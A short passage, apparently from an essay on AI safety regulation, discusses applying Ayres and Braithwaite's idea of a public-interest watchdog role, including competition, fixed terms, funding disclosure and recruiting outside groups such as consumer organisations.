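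Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to let rival groups compete for the role. This may be hard in AI safety, because the field is small and many of its evaluators, campaigners and company researchers know one another. A regulator could assign the role for a fixed term and require the holder to publish its funding sources. It could also sometimes choose a group from outside the field, such as a consumer or civil rights organisation, and pay for the technical help that group lacks.
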